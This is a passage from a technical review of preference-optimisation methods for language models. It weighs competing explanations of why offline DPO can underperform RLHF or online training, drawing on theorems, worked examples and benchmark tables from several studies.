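Yang and colleagues make a different claim about DPO's target, which doesn't depend on a limited model. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rival. Write D for the log-probability gap, log π(y+|x) − log π(y-|x), and Δr for the true reward difference. The RLHF optimum satisfies

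D_RLHF = D_ref + Δr/β.

The optimal RLHF policy favours y+ only if D_ref is greater than −Δr/β. When the reference policy favours y- too strongly, they say, RLHF keeps the wrong order to stay near the reference, while DPO has a different target. Their Theorem 3.5 states that the two objectives are equivalent if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data.

The formula itself casts doubt on this. The margin of the RLHF optimum is β(D_RLHF − D_ref), which equals Δr whatever the sign of D_RLHF. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, y+ wins a fraction σ(Δr) of the time, and the expected DPO loss at margin m is

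−σ(Δr) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(Δr)) log σ(−m).

This is lowest at m = Δr, so DPO's optimum on the pair has the same gap as RLHF's. With Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, the gap moves by 10. If D_ref is −5, both methods end at 5 and favour y+. If D_ref is −15, both end at −5, with y- still about 150 times as likely as y+. The condition determines only whether their shared optimum ranks the responses correctly.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's algebra is valid for either sign. They attribute the difference to the loss, which they say always falls as the gap widens and so drives the gap to infinity. But the gap diverges only if every label on the pair favours y+, as in the setting of Fisch and colleagues, and in that case it diverges whether or not the condition holds.

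Their proof that the objectives differ when the condition fails has the same problem. It compares the RLHF optimum with a policy whose gap is slightly wider and calculates a lower DPO loss for the second policy. The calculation includes only labels that favour y+, and it never uses the assumption that the condition fails. The same steps would therefore show that the methods differ when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

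Both methods therefore share this fault, because both reward improvement relative to the reference policy. DPO's weakening gradient may still slow its progress towards the same target, but that is a separate problem.

### What ranking accuracy measures

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition when they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy, with β = 0.1 and pairs based on UltraFeedback. The reference policy's gaps had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward shifted them by only 0.20 on average. Even an exact optimum would therefore leave most wrongly ordered pairs in the wrong order, so low ranking accuracy after training isn't evidence that DPO failed to optimise its objective.

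The figure of 0.20 implies a mean reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, y+ would then win about 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores probably use a different scale. A larger reward difference would lower the violation rate, but even a difference of 1 would shift the gap by only 10, so many pairs would probably remain in the wrong order.

The wrong order is also probably not always bad. A longer answer usually has a lower probability than a shorter one. Fifty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower the log-probability by about 35. A reference policy can therefore give y- a higher probability than y+ because y- is shorter, even if the policy would normally write something as good as y+. Much of the wide spread in the gaps may reflect length and wording rather than quality.

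To test the effect of a bad reference policy, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran preference training on the rest. They compared DPO with constrained preference optimisation (CPO), their own method, which demands a larger margin on each pair. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
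|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO recovered much better than DPO from the bad starting point. However, the experiment didn't include RLHF with the same reference policies, so it can't show that RLHF would have done better than DPO. Training on bad answers also made the starting model worse at writing, which would hurt DPO even if its objective matched RLHF's.

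CPO's success may have little to do with the reference policy ranking pairs in the wrong order. Its extra margin is γ(1/π_ref(y+|x) + 1/π_ref(y-|x)), where γ is 0.25 in the main experiments. If a whole response has a probability of 10^−40, the margin exceeds 10^39. If the code follows the formula literally, no pair reaches its target and the gradient weight stays near 1 throughout training. CPO would then push hard on every pair, including those that the reference policy already ranks correctly.

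Yang and colleagues also tried a more direct correction, setting every negative gap in the reference policy to zero before computing the DPO loss so that no training target is negative. With an ordinary reference policy, this version won 23.9% of length-controlled comparisons, while CPO won 34.0%. If negative targets were the main problem, removing them should have recovered more of CPO's advantage.

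## The view that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy

Misspecification gives RLHF an advantage when the reward model can represent something that the policy can't. Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF can have an advantage even when both networks can represent the same rewards, because learning a good reward function takes fewer comparisons than learning a good policy.

It isn't obvious why training a reward model first should help. RLHF fits its reward model to the same comparisons that DPO uses, often starting from the same SFT model. Sampling new responses adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model labels them, not people. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can lose information but can't create any.

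### Judging a response and writing one

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every network that has one.

As in Shi and colleagues' two-token task, a policy's probabilities for the first token have to take into account the rewards of the possible endings. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy makes all two-token responses equally likely. If the first token is a, the two possible endings have rewards 3 and 0. If it is b, both endings have reward 2. A reward model only has to output these four scores. The optimal policy has to choose a with probability (e³ + 1)/(e³ + 1 + 2e²), or 59%, even though the average reward after b is higher. For a 50-token summary,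 the corresponding sums run over every possible ending.

Swamy and colleagues point out that a policy's next-token scores are the logarithms of such sums. DPO therefore has to learn the sums directly, even though its loss looks like a reward model's. Rewards and policies can be converted into each other, but getting from rewards to a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

The second part of the argument is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even if they are large enough to represent both. The first stage of RLHF should therefore find a simple reward function that fits the comparisons, and the second stage can only return a policy that is optimal for it. DPO instead searches among all policies, including those whose implicit reward is complicated.

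In the earlier example with three votes to one, the comparisons fixed the ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2 but not the probability of y3. Suppose y1 is a concise summary and y2 and y3 both ramble. A reward model that has learned to penalise rambling gives y3 a low score, so RLHF makes y3 unlikely. A reward function that penalises rambling in y2 but rewards it in y3 fits the data equally well but is more complicated.

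Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons if the direct fit considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards and the network can represent all of those policies. But the proof works for any subset of reward functions, so experiments are needed to show whether reward models learn simple functions and whether those functions are good.

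### The same loss on different data

Many earlier comparisons set DPO against PPO, which changed the loss as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and the offline runs used about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online runs, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model chose the best as y+ and the worst as y-. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. These are the average win rates over three runs:

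| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 percentage points when both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps. At 1.4B parameters, following offline DPO with online DPO beat a second offline epoch by 7 points. A single win rate on 600 prompts has a sampling error of about 2 points, so these gaps are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

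GPT-4o's preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Swamy and colleagues also scored each policy on a combination of how well it fit the comparisons and its KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO model on this measure too.

The two arms differed in more than their data, though. The online arm used the model's probabilities at the sampling temperature of 0.1, which multiplies token scores by ten before the softmax. A given change in the scores therefore moves the margin further, somewhat as a larger β would. The online runs also drew all their samples once, from the starting policy, so they were one round of iterative DPO rather than continuous online training.

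### Tests of the rival explanations

Song and colleagues argue that offline data can't keep a policy close to the reference. Swamy and colleagues reply that both arms used the same regulariser and still performed differently. They add that a KL penalty like HyPO's doesn't fully close the performance gap, and that SimPO, a related method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Their first point is weak because the reference policy affects the DPO loss only through the responses in the data, so the same formula constrains a policy more effectively when the policy generated those responses.

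Swamy and colleagues tested whether extra samples help even if they contain no new information, much as a Sudoku becomes easier when someone fills in more squares. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is evidence against a benefit from more prompts, though the experiment didn't vary the number of responses per prompt.

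Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. With the 1.4B model, offline DPO now won 56.8% of comparisons, online DPO from the SFT model won 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model won 65.2%. They conclude that varied data don't explain the gap, because online DPO still added 8.4 points to the offline DPO model's win rate.

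But the advantage of online DPO from the SFT model shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since that run mostly relabelled samples from the same SFT policy. Their own hypothesis doesn't obviously predict the smaller advantage, because the reward model should still be easier to learn than the policy by the same margin. The result fits better with the view that offline DPO does worse because it trains on other models' responses. This evidence isn't decisive, since the experiment also replaced human labels with GPT-4o's.

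### Tasks on which judging is no easier

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4B model.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries. Generating so few tokens requires little planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and supplied the reference summaries for the evaluation. The win rate was 6.3% after SFT, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. The online round added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on full summaries.

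The second task made summaries harder to judge. The reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. The model was not given the reference, so judging accurately would require predicting its exact words, and a model that could do that could also write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO 0.352 and a second epoch of offline DPO 0.358.

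Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but both have simpler explanations. At a temperature of 0.1, many of the 25 two-word summaries for a prompt were probably identical or nearly so, which would leave the reward model little to choose between. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward depended on text that neither network was given. A reward model that can't predict the reward will give poor labels, whatever the reason for its advantage on other tasks.

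The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They may be right, but a gap that narrowed as the data grew would have been better evidence that the two networks need different amounts of data.

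### How well the implicit reward generalises

The hypothesis also implies that a separate reward model should rank unseen responses better than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues measured the likelihood each model assigned to the human choices on held-out pairs. At 1.4B parameters, the likelihood was 0.593 for the separate reward model, 0.567 for a policy trained without a reference model and 0.526 for DPO.

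Some of this difference may come from the training settings. A constant margin of about 0.1 would give DPO's likelihood of 0.526, so the DPO model had barely separated the pairs. The reward model used ten times DPO's learning rate and trained for twice as many steps. Swamy and colleagues chose the low rate for DPO because it gave better performance, but that rate may not work well for ranking responses.

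Their other test doesn't depend on the size of the margins. They sampled up to 25 summaries from a policy and kept the one with the highest score. With enough samples, the separate reward model's choices won most often, followed by those of the policy trained without a reference and then DPO's.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared separate reward models with implicit rewards across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. They chose each method's settings by validation accuracy. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

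When Mistral-7B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was more accurate than the separate reward model on held-out pairs from the same source (81.1% to 78.8%), but it was still less accurate on other datasets (62.6% to 64.6%). One exception was the reasoning section of the original RewardBench, where the implicit reward of Gemma-2B, trained on the same conversations, scored 73.6% and the separate model scored 62.0%.

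To test whether this affects the final policy, Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B and varied only the source of the labels. After offline DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two rounds labelled by a separate reward model raised this to 13.9%, while two rounds labelled by the implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%. New samples alone therefore account for little of the gain in this experiment.

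The smaller gain could have a cause other than poor generalisation. A DPO policy is already the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, so further training on that reward can't change it much. A separate reward model can help because it ranks some responses differently from the policy, provided that it is right often enough.

### Why the same network generalises differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on how hard it is to write a response. A separate reward model scores a response with the inner product ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the network's hidden embedding of the whole response and u is a trained vector. If h is fixed, a step on one comparison changes the score of an unseen response z in proportion to

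⟨h_z, h_y+ − h_y-⟩.

The score of z rises if its embedding is more closely aligned with that of y+ than with that of y-. Hidden embeddings partly reflect meaning, so the score of a good paraphrase should rise along with that of y+.

The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response. Its change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in z and one in a training response, like the sum behind the CHES score. A pair's coefficient is positive if the two tokens match, but it can be negative if they differ, particularly when each would be likely in the other's place. For example, if "great" and "excellent" could both come next, making "great" more likely lowers the probability of "excellent", because both probabilities come from the same softmax, whereas a reward model's score doesn't involve this tradeoff.

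The difference is extreme when responses are one token long and embeddings are fixed. A DPO step changes only the output vectors of y+ and y-, so the gap in implicit reward between two tokens that never appeared in training stays the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward ranks such tokens no better than chance. A separate reward model, with enough training, correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin direction for its training data ranks correctly.

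Their experiments trained the whole network. In one, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the dispreferred ones disagreed, with only four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was right every time, but the implicit reward was right 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, as would be expected if raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others with the same meaning.

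On ordinary preference data the differences were smaller and didn't all favour the separate model. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
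| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model when the wording changed, but better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues, using Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, found that the separate model did better on RewardBench's reasoning section, scoring 83.0% against 71.7% for the implicit reward. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they found gaps of at most 3 points, whereas Razin and colleagues found gaps of more than 10. The separate model's advantage evidently depends on the models and training settings as well as the kind of test.

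These accuracies bear directly on bad solutions because the implicit reward is calculated from the policy's probabilities. If this reward ranks a good paraphrase below a bad one, training has made the good paraphrase less likely, relative to the bad one, than it was under the reference policy.

### Judging without being able to write

Razin and colleagues also prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one without becoming able to write the correct ones. They use this result to dispute Swamy and colleagues' claim that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses less well because it has to learn something as complicated as a generator.

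This is because the implicit reward measures how much a policy's probabilities have changed from the reference policy's. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ by multiplying the probabilities of the correct answers by the same factor, at most e^(δ/β), and slightly lowering the rest. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in 10^20 attempts, the new policy still almost never produces one.

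They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and a separate reward model 98.0%. The policy used to compute the implicit reward produced no valid routes.

This undermines one explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy, but not the whole hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may still explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF differ. Their example also doesn't show an advantage for RLHF. The policy described above is the RLHF optimum for a reward that is δ higher for correct answers, so RLHF with the same β would hardly ever find a valid route either.

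### Equal size and unequal difficulty

One objection is that reward models usually have the same architecture as the policy and are at least as large. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the standard argument from learning theory fails here, because if both networks can represent the same functions, there are equally many to search through. They therefore rely on the tendency of neural networks to find simple functions first. Shi and colleagues prove that reward learning can need less data, but this doesn't answer the objection because their proof relies on a method that is impractical at scale.

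As evidence that judging summaries is simple, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of several samples. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, while larger policies wrote better summaries. A small network may therefore be enough to judge them. But the larger reward models might also have done no better because the comparisons were too few or too noisy. Swamy and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the learned functions directly, but suggest doing so by studying the networks' internal workings.

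They describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. The strength of that support depends on which alternatives they tested. They didn't refute the idea that reward models generalise better to new data, but considered it incomplete because it left the cause unexplained. They didn't test competition between tokens with similar meanings, which is one possible cause. They also didn't test the squeezing effect, even though online DPO should reduce it, because online DPO also replaces dispreferred responses from other models with ones the policy is likely to write. All the policies they trained summarised Reddit posts, so the experiments don't show whether the same explanation holds for dialogue or code.

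The hypothesis is also better at explaining why offline DPO improves a model less than online training does than why it can make a model worse. In these experiments, offline DPO nearly doubled the SFT model's win rate, so it reached a good solution, which online training improved further. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, iterative DPO did damage even though its labels came from actual tests and were therefore accurate.

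## The view that data and tuning cause most of the failures

Offline DPO worked well in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, and developers of released models still use it. Any theory that DPO's loss or gradient leads training to bad solutions must also explain these successes. A sceptic's simpler explanation is that most failures come from badly chosen pairs, too high a learning rate or too many epochs, and that careful developers avoid these mistakes.

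### DPO in released models

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code and settings behind a family of chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They started from Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the policy answers mathematics problems and follows precise instructions, and receives a reward only when a program confirms that its response is correct.

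To make the preference pairs, they drew four models at random from a pool for each prompt. GPT-4o rated the four responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The response with the highest average rating became y+, and one of the lower-rated responses, chosen at random, became y-. For some prompts, one response came from the SFT model, and including these pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses.

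These are the 405B model's scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the average by 2.7 points, but AlpacaEval accounts for about four-fifths of that. The other eight benchmarks gained only 0.6 points on average, and mathematics scores fell, though RLVR later more than made up the loss. The 8B model's gains were broader. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO on the Tülu 3 data raised that model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0, and its MATH score from 31.2 to 42.6.

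DPO may also prepare a model for the next stage, RLVR. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on school mathematics problems, starting from either an SFT model or a DPO model. The run from the SFT model reached as much training reward as the run from the DPO model, but moved further from its reference policy. They also found that runs from stronger starting models usually did better on test questions.

Later models follow the same order. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT and DPO followed by RLVR, which raised scores further. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports complementary gains from preference pairs ranked by a GPT judge and pairs in which a stronger model wrote y+ and a weaker one wrote y-. Controlling response length during DPO lowered performance somewhat, but made answers more concise and could help the reinforcement learning that followed. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from the Allen Institute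 for AI, so they are not independent successes.

### Comparisons that shrink the gap

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the 13B Tülu 2 model on each of 14 preference datasets. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before DPO. Afterwards it ranged from 51.5, with conversations from Chatbot Arena, to 61.0, with a version of UltraFeedback. They also ran PPO on five of the datasets, using the same starting model and the same comparisons. PPO scored higher on all five, but only by 0.7 points on average, while DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across those datasets.

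This is good evidence that data matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO for a model's average score. The scores for coding tell a different story:

| Training data | Coding after DPO | Coding after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 | 47.7 |

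PPO improved coding with all five datasets, while DPO made it worse with three of them. Bad data alone can't explain this, since both methods learned from the same comparisons. The safety results fit the sceptic's account better, because training on Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score with both methods, from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

Lambert and colleagues later found DPO slightly ahead of PPO when both used the same prompts and preference data. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. The researchers trained the reward model once and didn't tune it, so PPO might have done better with more tuning.

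*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven other losses that train a policy directly on fixed pairs. Every method started from the same SFT model, used the same pairs and was tuned with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, a 3B model won 35.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries after SFT. Seven of the eight methods raised this to between 90.2% and 92.6%, a spread that could easily be chance on 500 summaries.

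The remaining method, ASFT, reached a win rate of 87.2%. Its original version has no β, and adding and tuning one raised the win rate by 43 points. A comparison without this tuning would have made ASFT look like a failure.

The differences were clearer when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the scores of y+ and y-. Models trained with these losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard. Cal-DPO, ASFT, NCA and APO-Zero use pointwise losses, which push the score of y+ up and that of y- down separately. Models trained with these scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The pattern was the same for Mistral 7B, and on mathematics pairwise losses did at least as well as pointwise ones.

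This result is some evidence against the view that DPO fails because its loss depends only on the margin. Cal-DPO kept preferred responses from becoming less likely in Mouiche and Bahi's measurements, yet the pairwise losses gave better models. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses keep adjusting the model on pairs it has already learned, which uses up capacity that harder pairs need. They tested only offline methods, so their results don't show whether tuning would close the gap with online training.

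### Learning rate, β and epochs

The settings for DPO itself can decide whether it helps or harms. Lambert and colleagues trained an early Tülu 3 model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with a length-normalised version, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
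| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10^−7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only two of the seven DPO runs beat the SFT model, although UltraFeedback had been the best dataset for Tülu 2. Raising β, lowering the learning rate and training for fewer epochs each improved on the run with β = 5 that scored 53.4. All three changes limit how far the policy moves, so these results are consistent with Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' finding that quality peaks early and then declines.

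The β values of the two losses are not comparable. With length normalisation, the margin is β times the difference between the average log-ratios per token. At β = 5, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 0.4 per token, or 80 in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 reaches the same margin with a total difference of 20. The length-normalised loss with β = 5 therefore lets the policy move further for responses of that length.

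Lambert and colleagues chose the length-normalised loss because only this version beat the SFT model. But they tried just one setting of ordinary DPO, and it scored higher than the length-normalised loss with β = 5 at the same learning rate and number of epochs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that normalisation caused the improvement.

The best learning rate also depends on the data. For the 70B model, two mixtures of preference data swapped rank when the rate changed. At 5 × 10^−7, the first scored 72.7 and the second 71.1. At 2 × 10^−7, the first scored 71.2 and the second 74.4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets with the settings fixed for each model, which can favour whichever dataset suits those settings. The best rate also depends on the starting model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3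 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues argue that a consistent difference in quality between the two responses can be enough to make preference data useful, even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. They call this the delta learning hypothesis.

In one test, they counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO left the average close to the original, at 6.1. The preference for three headings over two had taught the model to add more headings, far beyond the number in the data. The same tendency can let a model produce better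 answers than its training examples.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 3B write every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every dispreferred one. No judge ranked them. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on these pairs:

| Model or training data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| The same, after DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
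| The same, after DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

Training on the pairs from weaker models worked as well as training on GPT-4o's rankings of responses from much stronger models. For OLMo 2 7B, it gave an average score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original preference data. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between y+ and y- grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

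Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where the student, both teachers and the correct answer are each represented by a direction. On average, each update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Part of this difference points towards the correct answer. The rest consists of the teachers' errors, which in a space with many dimensions are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors.

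Suppose the student classifies 79.5% of cases correctly and the teachers only 66.7% and 56.4%, and that their errors are all unrelated. If the student's direction has length 1, adding 0.1 times the difference between the teachers' directions raises the student's accuracy to 79.7%. Adding 0.2 times the difference instead lowers it to 79.3%, and adding all of it lowers it to 70.8%. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only for a limited amount of training. It uses a simpler loss than DPO's, one that never weakens as the model learns, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop a real run.

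### When a fixed pair teaches style

The argument requires that the errors in the data don't overwhelm the signal. In October 2026 Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argued that two fixed generators create systematic errors, because each has habits unrelated to quality. If p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' responses that have some feature, that feature identifies the preferred response with accuracy

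1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points alone identify y+ 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs from these two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same shortcut. With many generators, a model that often uses bullet points writes y+ in some pairs and y- in others.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced the responses. The table shows the change in average benchmark score after DPO:

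| Trained model | Many generators, ranked by a judge | One fixed pair (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

In some cases the shortcut was length. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, whereas y+ was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The responses in the OLMo 2 pairs differed little in length, but four of the five trained models still did much worse with these pairs than with the original data, so length can't be the only problem. On mathematics prompts, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text and answer markers. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random preferred response above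 a random dispreferred one, was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another.

Training on the fixed pairs was also sensitive to the learning rate. A rate of 10^−6 often damaged the model badly, so Curci and colleagues extended their search to rates as low as 10^−8. Average changes near zero may therefore partly reflect runs in which training hardly changed the model.

A classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not that DPO learned it. Curci and colleagues also found that the implicit reward ranked about 27% more of the training pairs correctly with fixed generators, without a matching gain on benchmarks. They read this as evidence of learned shortcuts, assuming that the quality difference was the same in both datasets. But they had replaced the responses, which may have changed that difference. The better results with nine generators support their explanation, although Mistral-7B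 didn't improve.

It is still unclear why Geng and colleagues' fixed pair worked so well. Curci and colleagues used different generators and mostly trained smaller models. They also left out AlpacaEval, which accounted for about a third of the average gain from Geng and colleagues' best pair. A change of style can win comparisons on AlpacaEval, but style alone is unlikely to explain why the model trained on that pair also gained 11 points on MATH.

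### Avoiding a failure without removing its cause

Most of these results are compatible with the view that DPO's gradient causes the failures. Good data and careful tuning may keep a run away from the conditions in which DPO fails, without changing how DPO behaves under them. For example, Razin and colleagues' CHES filter prevented the drop in refusals by removing preference pairs, and left the loss function unchanged.

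Poor responses can't explain one result in Geng and colleagues' own experiments. Only two of their 21 Qwen combinations made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest generator, the 72B model, and the dispreferred ones came from the 32B or the 14B model. The log-probabilities of both y+ and y- fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. The small quality gap between the responses would explain why the model learned little, but not why it got worse, since pairs with no difference left the model almost unchanged in the headings experiment.

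Successful tuning does not identify the cause either. A lower learning rate, a larger β and fewer epochs keep the policy near its starting point, which would limit the damage whether it came from similar pairs, squeezing or a misspecified reward. Developers also choose which runs to release. Lambert and colleagues list data mixtures for the 8B model with averages from 60.5 to 62.3, and they kept one that did well. Their success proves that offline DPO can reach good solutions, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary run does.

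*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO lowered OLMo-7B-SFT's average score on seven benchmarks by 1.6 points, and that DPO with an added SFT term lowered it by 4.9. Better settings might have prevented both drops.

Developers can't yet recognise safe data in advance, which weakens the sceptic's reply that a fault matters little if good practice reliably avoids it. Pairing a larger generator with a smaller one gave excellent results for Geng and colleagues but poor ones for Curci and colleagues. In the Curci study, models also ranked the training pairs more accurately when the data were worse. For now, developers have to train a model on the data and test what it writes.

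## What controlled comparisons say about the rival explanations

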